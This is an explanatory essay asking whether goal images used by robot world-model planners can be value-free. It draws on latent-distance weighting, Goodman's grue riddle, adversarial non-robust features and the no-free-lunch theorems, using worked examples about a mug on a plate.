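# Inductive bias, the new riddle of induction and whether a visual goal can be value-free

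## How does a picture become a goal for a machine?

Goal-image planning is a method in robotics and machine learning for telling a machine what to do by showing it a goal image, which is a picture of the result it should bring about, such as a block in a marked corner or a cup on a shelf. The machine predicts where its possible actions would lead, compares each predicted outcome with the goal image, and acts until its situation looks close enough.

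Other ways of setting a goal take more work. In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward, a number that rises as the machine does better, and a new task usually needs a new reward. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) point out in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* that with goal images, a person can change the task by changing the picture, without training a new reward predictor. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, call using goal images a common way of turning a pretrained model into a controller. But the machine still needs a measure of what counts as "close enough" to the picture, and the picture alone doesn't supply one.

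### From picture to action

A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. Most current planners use an encoder instead of comparing those numbers directly. An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a much shorter or more useful list of numbers, called the image's latent. Each position in the latent is a coordinate. The planner also needs a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a situation changes under each possible action. Here, the world model takes the current latent and an action and predicts the next latent.

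Planning then runs in a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into one latent and the goal image into another.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions. For each sequence the world model predicts the latent after the first action, takes that prediction as its new starting point, and continues to the end of the sequence.
3. The planner measures how far each final predicted latent lies from the goal latent and keeps the sequence that ends nearest.
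4. The robot carries out all or part of that sequence, takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

Write p for the latent that the world model predicts at the end of a sequence and g for the latent of the goal image. The planner looks for the actions that make this number as small as possible:

‖p − g‖² = (p₁ − g₁)² + (p₂ − g₂)² + … + (pₙ − gₙ)²

The latent distance is the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The usual search is the cross-entropy method, which draws a few hundred random action sequences from a bell curve, scores each one and keeps the best few. It refits the curve to those and draws again. After some rounds, the centre of the curve serves as the plan.

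### Three systems that plan this way

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that learns its encoder and world model together from recordings of images and actions, without rewards. Training mainly reduces the difference between the predicted next latent and the latent of the image that actually came next. On its own, this would allow the encoder to make prediction perfect by giving every image the same latent, which would be useless for planning because every plan would end at distance zero from every goal. A second training term prevents this collapse by pushing the latents towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions. The model is small, with 15 million parameters and latents of 192 numbers. At each decision in its block-pushing task, the search samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, and repeats this up to 30 times.

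For *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2, an encoder network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images. They froze it, so only the world model learned from the robot recordings. They argued that perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, and that relearning it for each environment wastes effort. With repeated replanning, the system reached 98% of its goals in a simulated maze and 90% in Push-T, a task in which a disk pushes a T-shaped block into place.

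*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) does the same on a larger scale and with real robots. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the latents of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a world model on top of it with less than 62 hours of robot video. The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. Using three goal images in turn, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in position, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

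V-JEPA 2 adds up absolute differences between coordinates instead of squared ones, and this choice can change which plan counts as closest to the goal. Suppose one plan misses the goal by 3 in one coordinate and 0 in another, while a second plan misses by 2 in both. The first plan is closer if we add absolute differences (3 against 4), but the second is closer if we add squared differences (8 against 9).

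A situation can look like the goal and still be a long way from it. Much recent work on these systems addresses this problem, which is easy to confuse with the separate question of what the goal is. In Mylonas and Spyropoulos's simulation, a ball must reach a point on the far side of a wall, and a position just across the wall from that point scores well even though the ball has to go round through a doorway. They corrected the distance measure by learning from the order of images along successful runs, and success rose from 54% to 98%. Liu and colleagues proved that a planner can stall even with perfect predictions. In their example, situations lie on the curve (s, s²) and the goal is at s = 2. The squared distance to the goal is about 15.3 at s = −1.5 but 18 at s = −1, which is further along the only route. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead therefore stays where it is, and nearby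 waypoints fix this.

These repairs help a machine reach the pictured situation, but they do not define what counts as having reached it. The ball worlds come with a signal that shows whether the ball has arrived, and Liu and colleagues still judged success by comparing physical measurements with the final goal.

### A white mug on a plate

Suppose someone shows a robot a photograph of a white mug on a plate and wants the robot to bring that situation about. The photograph also shows grey morning light, a pattern printed on the mug, a handle that points to the left, a few crumbs, and a chair pushed back from the table. Two people could use this same photograph but want the robot to reproduce different details. Someone laying the table for breakfast would accept the handle at any angle, while a photographer who has to match an earlier catalogue picture might insist on the handle's direction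 and the light.

A spoken request for a mug on a plate can leave out which way the handle points, but a photograph has to show the mug at some particular angle. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) describes the same problem for goals given as three-dimensional scans. Producing a scan, even a synthetic one, requires placing everything in the scene, although the task may constrain only one object. Assran and colleagues list the reliance on goal images among the limits of V-JEPA 2 and expect that people outside the laboratory will often find it more natural to state goals in words.

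A factor of variation is a way in which scenes can differ. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives pose, content, the location of objects and lighting conditions as examples for natural images. Researchers who test world models vary such factors on purpose. The test platform in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) lets them change colours, sizes and backgrounds, as well as mass and friction, which do not show in a single frame. So the photograph of the mug specifies many things that its owner may not care about, and leaves open some that the owner may care about very much, such as whether the mug is made of china or painted plastic.

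In laboratory tests, researchers have already specified which factors count towards success. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, and many others use simulated tasks of this kind, and Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, compare several of the tasks' criteria. In the cube task, where an arm carries a block, a trial succeeds if the block ends within 4 centimetres of its position in the goal image, regardless of where the arm is. In Push-T, the disk and the block must both be near their pictured positions, and the block must be at roughly the right angle. Two further tasks had no suitable criterion, so Hara and Suzuki wrote one. They first considered a tolerance of 4 centimetres for the robot's hand, but found that many trials then counted as successes before the robot had moved, so they reduced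 it to 2 centimetres.

The planner uses none of this. Hara and Suzuki stress that the latent distance alone ranks the candidate plans, and that somebody applies the criterion only afterwards, when scoring the trial. For the mug there may be no written criterion, in which case the robot's only standard for success is how the encoder represents the photograph.

### What the encoder ignores and how it weights the rest

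An encoder affects the answer through the differences it drops and through the size it gives to the differences it keeps. A toy encoder with two coordinates makes both visible. Let the first coordinate be the mug's position in centimetres and the second the handle's angle in degrees multiplied by some number b. The latent distance is then

(position error)² + b² × (angle error)²

One plan leaves the mug 2 centimetres out of place with the handle at exactly the right angle. Another puts the mug exactly in place with the handle 30 degrees off. If b is 1, the plans' penalties are 4 and 900, so the planner selects the first plan. If b is 0.05, the penalties are 4 and 2.25, so it selects the second. If b is 0, the angle adds no penalty, and the robot will leave the handle wherever it ends up.

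When b = 0, the encoder ignores a difference between images, which is called an invariance. Designers often want this. Assran and colleagues chose their training method partly because it lets the encoder skip unpredictable details, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving object. An encoder may also keep a factor only roughly. When Hara and Suzuki used linear regression to read the position of a robot's hand from LeWorldModel's latents, the typical error was 3.2 centimetres, above the 2 centimetres their criterion allowed. Maes and colleagues found that a cube's orientation was hard to recover from the latents of LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a third system, so the direction of a mug's handle may be hard to recover too.

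An encoder that ignores nothing still leaves open how much each difference between images should count. *Representation Learning* (2012), an influential review, recommends separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little as is practical, because designers often cannot tell in advance which variations a task will need, and several tasks with different needs may share one set of features. That is sensible advice for an encoder that will serve many purposes, but a goal-image planner still has to add the retained differences into a single number, the latent distance. That number depends on the weighting, which is how much each factor contributes to it.

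Sometimes developers set the weighting explicitly. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reproduces the planning cost of DINO-WM and a related system as their developers released them. That cost has one part for the image and another for the robot's sense of its own body, which has a weight of 0.1 on every task. More often, nobody has written the weighting down. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used an encoder that cuts each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,280 numbers, and their starting formula counts every number equally. Factors in the scene can still count unequally, because a change in the light can alter nearly every patch while a turned handle alters a few. Sakib and colleagues found that distances of this kind give a robot's arm far more weight than the object it handles.

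Sommer and Schilling (2026) proved in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that better prediction does not supply the missing weights. If we multiply one coordinate of every latent by a hundred and adjust an exact world model to predict the stretched coordinate, its predictions remain exact, but any difference in that coordinate now counts ten thousand times as much in the squared distance. They show that if two goals lie in different directions from the present situation, two equally exact models can disagree about which goal is nearer, by an arbitrarily large ratio. They conclude only that accurate prediction cannot show latent distance to be a good guide, not that it is a bad one. The second training term in LeWorldModel limits such stretching because it favours equal spread in every direction, but equal spread is itself one weighting among many.

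### Inductive bias and value

When an encoder receives a photograph of a kitchen it has never seen, its output depends on how it extends its training to new images. The training images alone cannot determine this, because many generalisations fit them equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in 1980. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense is called inductive bias, and a learner needs it to draw any conclusion about a new case. The term does not imply a fault, but having an inductive bias does not guarantee correct conclusions. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* adds that at least one of the generalisations that fit the examples gets every new case wrong.

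In V-JEPA 2 the bias has many sources. Assran and colleagues set the share of each video collection in the training mix by hand, according to what worked, and filtered the largest collection to resemble a few established sets of clips of human activity. They also chose how to cut the video into patches and which parts to hide. Each of these choices may affect whether two photographs of a mug end up close together or far apart.

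Whether such decisions involve values is a separate question, and the terms for discussing it come from the philosophy of science. The value-free ideal holds that social, political and ethical values should stay out of the reasoning by which scientists assess and accept results. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* traces much of the recent debate to the philosopher Heather Douglas, who criticised the ideal. Her definition of it covers the judgements at the heart of research, but not the choice of what to study. A goal image would be value-free if evidence and logic alone settled it, with no judgement about what is good, important or wanted.

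The claim to be tested is that no visual goal representation is value-free. For any encoder and latent distance that a machine uses to compare its situation with a goal image, the claim is that what the encoder ignores, or how the distance weights the rest, depends partly on a judgement about what is good, important or wanted. A single counterexample would refute this. One would exist if the images themselves, the structure of nature, the physics of the task or the limits of what the robot can control determined both which factors are relevant and how much weight each gets. It may also be that the owner of the photograph supplies the criterion and the machine only measures against it, in which case the value judgement might belong to the owner and not to the representation.

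## What does Goodman's grue problem show about learning from examples?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past observations never logically guarantee anything about future ones. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture published in 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a second problem remains even for someone who trusts the past as a guide. Any set of observations fits many patterns, and those patterns lead to different predictions about the next case. Goodman asked what makes one of them the right pattern to extend.

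Goodman first points out that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect that other pieces will, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the other men there are too. Both inferences go from "this F is G" to "all Fs are G", so their logical form cannot explain why the first is good and the second is bad.

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

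Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t has turned out to be green. Goodman introduces a new colour word, "grue", and a companion, "bleen":

- A thing that someone examines before t is grue if and only if it is green. Anything else is grue if and only if it is blue.
- A thing that someone examines before t is bleen if and only if it is blue. Anything else is bleen if and only if it is green.

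Suppose t is midnight tonight and jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green. Because they examined the stones before midnight, all thousand are also grue. If each stone supports "all emeralds are green", it equally supports "all emeralds are grue". Both generalisations fit every observation so far, but they predict different colours for a new emerald that a miner digs up tomorrow. It will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, because nobody examined it before midnight.

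In Goodman's version, the jewellers' stones stay green, and the hypothesis is only that the stones nobody has yet seen are blue, so no stone has to change colour. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses a simpler definition, on which a thing is grue at a given moment if it is green and the date is early, or blue and the date is late. Under that definition, an emerald that stays grue turns from green to blue.

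With other invented words, the same observations support almost any prediction. Goodman writes, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He defines an "emerose" as an emerald examined before t or a rose examined later. Every emerose so far has been grue, which supports the prediction that roses examined tomorrow will be blue.

Goodman had no doubt that the next emerald would be green. He called "green" a well-behaved predicate (a predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others) and "grue" an ill-behaved one, but he had no account of the difference.

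### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

Most people object that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, while "green" can be defined without one. Goodman considered several ways to turn this objection into a rule. A rule against generalisations that mention a particular time or place would not exclude "all emeralds are grue", which mentions neither. If the rule also excluded any generalisation equivalent to one that mentions a time or place, it would exclude every generalisation, because "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

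The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested that some predicates are purely qualitative, meaning that they involve no particular time or place at all, and that we should generalise with those. Goodman replied by imagining a speaker who starts from the other pair of words. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the English colour words need explaining, and the explanation runs:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.
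- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue.

For this speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, the two languages mirror each other completely in syntax and semantics, so no test of wording or meaning can separate the good predicates from the bad.

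The symmetry matters for machines because it also holds for latents. One encoder could describe each stone with two numbers, c and s, where c is 0 if the stone is green and 1 if it is blue, and s is 0 if someone examined it before midnight and 1 if not. A second encoder keeps s but replaces c with u, which is 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Each pair of numbers determines the other, so both encoders keep the same information. If the goal is one of the jewellers' emeralds, its latent is (0, 0) in both encoders.

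| New stone, first examined tomorrow | Latent (c, s) | Squared distance to goal | Latent (u, s) | Squared distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Blue | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A machine that looks for the stone nearest to the goal picks the green one with the first encoder and the blue one with the second, even though both encoders preserve all the information about every stone and represent it accurately.

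A more practical reply to Goodman is that people can see whether a stone is green without a clock, but cannot tell whether it is grue without knowing whether midnight has passed. This is true of human eyes, but not of a camera that swaps its green and blue channels at midnight. Among stones that nobody has examined before, the camera would give the same reading for all the grue ones, whether it photographed them before or after midnight, and its owner would need a clock to pick out the green ones. One can answer that such a camera must contain a clock. This is a fair point and may be the start of a solution, but it relies on how cameras physically work. Goodman concluded only that the wording and meaning of predicates are not enough to distinguish those that support induction from those that don't.

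More evidence of the same general kind does not settle which hypotheses gain support from their instances either. Experience with iron seems to make copper's conductivity easier to generalise, because it supports a wider hypothesis: all things made of one material are alike in conductivity. But Goodman pointed out that the same experience fits a rival hypothesis, that any group of things is alike in conductivity if its members are all of one material or all on one desk. To prefer the first, we must already know which wider hypotheses deserve support from their instances, which was the original question.

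### Projectibility and entrenchment

Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if we may rightly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and the term now applies to predicates too. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and Goodman's explanation was that "green" is much better entrenched. People have used "green", or other words for the same things, in a great many past predictions, while hardly anyone has used "grue" in one.

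The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Goodman's rule in detail. One hypothesis overrides another if both fit the evidence equally well and the first uses much better entrenched predicates. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have a thousand supporting instances, no counterexamples and more emeralds to examine. The first overrides the second because "green" has a longer record of use than "grue" and is therefore better entrenched.

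The record has to consist of predictions that people really made. Counting successes alone would not favor "green" over "grue", because until midnight any successful prediction that a stone would be green would have succeeded just as well with "grue" in its place.

Many philosophers disagree with Goodman here, because if some early community had happened to talk of grue and bleen, the same rule would tell its descendants to expect blue emeralds tomorrow. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, says that for all we know, entrenchment reflects an accident of history. Dorst reports that this is the common view, but that few people have argued for it with much rigour. He distinguishes saying which inductive inferences are acceptable from saying why they are. Entrenchment might identify the acceptable inferences without explaining what makes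 them acceptable.

Goodman would not have accepted that division. He held that we justify rules of inference and the particular inferences we accept by adjusting each to fit the other, and that no further justification is available for deduction or induction. On this view, anyone who complains that history could have gone differently is demanding a guarantee that nobody has for logic either.

Dorst takes Goodman's theory more seriously than most, but argues that Goodman's own reasoning undermines it. He draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Those answers don't show which operation the person meant by "plus". The same doubt applies to colour words. Every use of "green" before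 midnight fits both the meaning green and the meaning grue, so past usage may not reveal which predicate has become entrenched. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature.

An encoder also has a history, made up of the images it learned from and the task it learned to do, and its designers choose part of that history. But a history is a matter of fact, and how often people have used a word is not a judgement about what is good or important. So even if Goodman's answer is right, it does not make the choice between green and grue a value judgement. His riddle shows that the observations and the form of the hypotheses are not enough to settle the choice. Something else must settle it, which could be a habit, a preference or a fact about nature, and the philosophers W. V. Quine and David Lewis looked for it in nature.

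### Three conditions that fit one photograph

Goodman regarded prediction as a special case. The general problem is how to extend a description from any set of cases to others, and a robot with a goal image faces that problem too. It has one situation that counts as success and must treat countless others as successes or failures. Suppose the owner of the white mug photographs it on its plate at breakfast. The photographed situation meets all of these conditions:

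1. This mug is on the plate.
2. A white round thing is on the plate.
3. Someone photographs the situation before noon today and this mug is on the plate, or nobody does and this mug is on the floor.

They come apart in the afternoon, in situations that nobody photographed before noon:

| Situation in the afternoon | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The white mug is on the plate | met | met | not met |
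| A white bowl is on the plate and the mug is in a cupboard | not met | met | not met |
| The owner has painted the mug blue and put it on the plate | met | not met | not met |
| The mug is on the floor and the plate is empty | not met | not met | met |

The condition that mentions noon is the counterpart of grue. Nobody would want it, and entrenchment would rule it out because people have never used such a condition.

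But entrenchment does not choose between the mug and the white round thing, because "mug", "white" and "round" are all familiar words with long records of use. Under Goodman's definitions, when two conflicting hypotheses are both in good standing and neither overrides the other, both are "nonprojectible". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) makes the related point that an answer to the riddle has to do more than deal with grue. Even if a robot ruled out every strange predicate, a single goal photograph would still fit several sensible goals.

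An encoder that places the bowl's photograph very close to the mug's will let the robot stop once it has put the bowl on the plate. One that gives colour a large weight may send the robot to look for something white even when the right mug, now blue, is already in place.

The owner could rule out the second condition by adding a photograph of the blue mug on the plate, marked as a success, or one of the bowl, marked as a failure. But other pairs of ordinary conditions would still fit all the pictures. The successful pictures may all show the mug on one particular plate, in which case they fit both "on this plate" and "on any plate". If the camera always looks straight down, they fit both "the mug is on the plate" and "the mug is above the plate", and a robot could meet the second by holding the mug in the air. The owner can choose pictures that separate the conditions, but only by already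 knowing which one is right. The next emerald will show which prediction was true, but no later photograph shows by itself which condition the owner wanted.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

People rarely notice that they prefer green to grue, because other people share the preference. Image-recognition networks need not share it. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network classify an image completely differently. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, a network classified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Many researchers first assumed that the networks were relying on random noise in their training images.

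*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different explanation. It defines a feature as any rule that turns an image into a number, and calls a feature useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful whatever small change an adversary makes to the image, and non-robust if such a change can cancel or reverse the correlation. Ears and a tail are robust signs of a dog. The researchers suspected that photographs also contain non-robust signs that predict "dog" well but go unnoticed by people.

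They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the collection.
2. They gave each photograph a new target category and altered its pixels very slightly, until the network put it in that category.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target. To a person, the resulting collection looks wrongly labelled: a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
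4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

With targets chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original collection gave 95.3%. In a second version, each category always received the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. This second result is stronger evidence, because a little visible information can leak into random labels and raise the score, while in the second version it can only lower it.

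Buckner argues that these results reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine had tried to close it by saying that evolution tuned human senses to features worth generalising from. Human senses are not tuned to the features in the experiment, since an adversarial change by definition alters the network's answer but not a person's. Yet these features succeed on new cases, which is the usual test of a good generalisation. Quine's reply gives us some reason to trust the features that people find natural, but not to think that others will fail. Buckner suggests that networks may offer science another starting point in fields such as protein folding, where useful patterns might be too complex and spread out for people to grasp.

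The features in the experiment differ from grue because they carried over successfully to new photographs, whereas we expect predictions about grue emeralds to fail after midnight. They are more like a second set of colour words that also works. In the published version of his argument, Buckner likens to grue one kind of non-robust feature, a "containment", which mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. But Ilyas and colleagues say such mixtures cannot explain their results, because a network that had learned only from them would not have succeeded on ordinary photographs.

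Other researchers dispute how much the experiment shows. Eric Wallace argued that the new network had only picked up knowledge from the first one, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that non-robust features were the only knowledge that could have passed between the two. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive features from those that only exploit a blind spot in one network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the main cause of adversarial examples may be the way networks pack many features into overlapping patterns of activity, though they say there is still no consensus on the mechanism. Buckner's argument can still hold, because it requires only that some features be both predictive and invisible to people. *Useful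 nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are also common in medical images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more relevant to goal images. It compared four ways of training a network and found that non-robust features taken from networks trained with labels became largely useless to networks trained without labels. The encoders in DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel all learned without labels, so they may not rely on the features that Ilyas and colleagues found. The finding also weakens the idea that these features are in the images and equally available to any learner. Which features are useful to a network depends partly on the task people set for it.

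Human and machine features can also conflict without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary, unaltered photographs that standard networks get wrong and networks trained to resist attacks handle better, and it traces the errors to non-robust features. A robot's camera could capture such images in ordinary use.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple mathematical case that bears directly on latent distance. Take two categories whose images form two bell-shaped clouds of points, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The fitted clouds imply a distance of their own. If the directions vary independently, and σᵢ is the spread of the data in direction i, the squared distance between two points that differ by dᵢ in each direction is

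d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂² + … + dₙ²/σₙ²

A difference of 1 adds 100 to this sum in a direction where the spread is 0.1, but only 0.25 where the spread is 2. The adversary's budget uses the ordinary squared distance, in which both differences add 1. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the classifier's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two distances, and that training against attacks produces a blend of them. The distance that depends on spread comes from the data, while the ordinary distance comes from people's decision about which changes to an image count as small. The researchers call the latter a "human-selected notion of similarity".

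Buckner adds that a predictive feature may be an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from the way an instrument or a network processes its input, rather than noise or a real property of the scene. A lens flare in a photograph is a reliable sign of a bright light, but the lens helped to make it. Whether a pattern counts as an unwanted artefact can depend on what someone is trying to do. The director J.J. Abrams wanted the flares in his *Star Trek* film and reportedly had some added by computer. Likewise, if a flare crosses the photograph of the mug, whether the robot should move a lamp to recreate it depends on what the owner wants the picture for.

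## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove, and what do they leave open?

Goodman's riddle uses one invented colour word. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved machine-learning results that cover every possible way of extending labels from old cases to new ones. Researchers call them the no-free-lunch theorems because a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

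The version of the theorems that matters here concerns supervised learning, in which a learner receives correctly labelled examples and has to label new cases. The target function is the true rule that assigns every possible case its label. A learner's off-training-set error is the share of cases outside its examples that it labels wrongly. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, excludes the examples from this measure because a learner can get those right from memory.

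Wolpert proved that if we average this error over all possible target functions, counting each one equally, every learner gets the same result. With two labels, the average is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

### Eight images and six labels

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal, and the same arithmetic works for the white mug. Suppose that images of a kitchen can differ in only three ways. The mug is on the plate or on the floor, it is white or blue, and its handle points left or right. That makes eight possible images. The owner labels the two images of the white mug on the plate "goal reached" and the four images of a mug on the floor "goal not reached". The two images of the blue mug on the plate, one for each handle direction, have no label.

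Four target functions still fit the six labels. For each function, the table shows how many of the two missing labels each of three rules would get right.

| True labels (handle left, handle right) | "The mug is on the plate" | "The white mug is on the plate" | "The mug is on the plate, and it is white or its handle points left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| reached, reached | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| reached, not reached | 1 | 1 | 2 |
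| not reached, reached | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not reached, not reached | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each rule averages one correct answer out of two, and so would a rule that made the remaining pair of guesses. The owner could have labelled the first six images in 64 ways, and each leaves four ways to label the other two, so the average is the same over all 256 target functions.

More examples don't change this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If there are n possible cases and k possible labels, and the learner has seen m cases, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ target functions still fit the examples. For any new case, exactly one in k of those functions gives each label, whatever the examples were.

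The count treats every wrong label as equally wrong, and the theorem can fail if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a learner has to guess the angle of the mug's handle, which is equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 degrees, and we score the guess by its squared error. A guess of 30 has an average penalty of 600, while a guess of 0 averages 1,500. The middle guess does better because of how we measure error, even though the learner has learned nothing. The theorems take that measure as given, so they leave open how much each difference between images should count.

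### Emeralds and a prior that cannot learn

The same result holds for what someone should expect of the next emerald. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and then rules out the outcomes that the evidence contradicts. In *Gruesome predictions*, Neth (2026) compares three priors for two emeralds that may each be green (G) or blue (B). Here, an emerald is grue if it is green and examined first, or blue and examined second.

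| Prior | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second stone is green if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour sequence is equally likely | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every number of green stones is equally likely | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every number of grue stones is equally likely | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The first prior makes learning impossible, though it looks the fairest. Under it the stones are independent, like coin tosses, so after a thousand green emeralds the next one still has an even chance of being blue. Under the second prior, the same thousand stones raise the chance of another green one to 1,001 in 1,002. Under the third, with midnight as the dividing line in Goodman's example, they give a blue stone tomorrow that same chance. All three priors give the first stone an even chance of being green or blue.

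Schurz (2019) proves the point for longer sequences in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. For any method that predicts each colour from the colours before it, exactly one colour sequence produces each possible pattern of hits and misses. So over three stones, any method gets all three colours right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three sequences and none right in one sequence. This holds even for perverse methods, such as always predicting the colour that has been rarer so far, which can get every colour right when the colours alternate. Schurz used the theorem against the philosopher Roger White, who had tried to justify induction by arguing that most possible sequences are favourable to it.

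### Hume's problem or Goodman's?

Wolpert and others have presented the theorems as a mathematical form of Hume's argument about induction. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues from the proof that they formalise Goodman's riddle instead. For any concept C that a learner labels well, there is a second concept C′ that agrees with C on every training example and disagrees with it everywhere else. The learner receives the same examples in both cases and gives the same answers, so each new case it gets right under C is one it gets wrong under C′, and the gains and losses cancel.

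Grue and green are such a pair. Lauc adds that the theorems show that examples support too many conclusions, which was Goodman's complaint, not that we learn nothing from examples. Lauc also restates the riddle in the form of the theorem, saying that any strategy for extending predicates to new cases is right half the time when averaged over all possible languages.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the theorems closer to Hume. They compare them to his argument that logic alone cannot show that induction will succeed.

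We can accept both readings, because the construction comes from Goodman, but the sceptical conclusion people often draw from it, that no learner is better justified than any other, comes from Hume. Lauc's comparison is more useful for goal images, because the difficulty with the mug is that several patterns fit. In the kitchen example, C and C′ can be "the mug is on the plate" and "the white mug is on the plate", which agree on all six labelled images and disagree on the other two.

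### Does the average assume anything about the world?

Many critics object to counting every target function equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who share this objection, argue that equal counting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since it makes every unseen label a fair coin toss whatever the learner has already seen. They also cite an argument by Schurz about infinite sequences of two outcomes. Someone whose prior spreads probability evenly over these sequences must be certain that both outcomes will be equally frequent in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence. Holding this prior therefore means being sure that the world has no pattern to find, which is not a neutral position.

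Wolpert replies that the equal average is a mathematical tool for comparing learners, not a belief about the universe, and that rejecting it does not show which learner to use. If we average over all possible priors instead of all target functions, the learners come out equal again, so a critic has to defend some particular uneven prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this raises the same problem for priors, because Wolpert now has to explain why every prior should count equally.

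A weaker theorem avoids the dispute because it needs no average. For any learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the kitchen example, each rule gets both missing labels wrong in one row of the table, and in that same row another rule gets both right. The weaker theorem also allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same situations and in others too, so no learner is best.

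### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own reply is that the theorems apply to procedures that draw conclusions from data alone, whereas many standard methods also need a model, meaning an explicit set of assumptions that the user supplies. For example, a Bayesian method needs a prior, and empirical risk minimisation needs a list of candidate rules, from which it picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

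We can then justify the method relative to its model. For instance, suppose the list holds N rules and the learner has n labelled images, drawn independently from the same source as the images it will meet later. With 95% probability, no rule's long-run error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than

√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 images, this is about 7 percentage points. That is a good reason to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes rather than the one with the most. The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not imply that any rule on the list is good. If the labels were coin tosses, the rules would be wrong about half the time on the examples as well.

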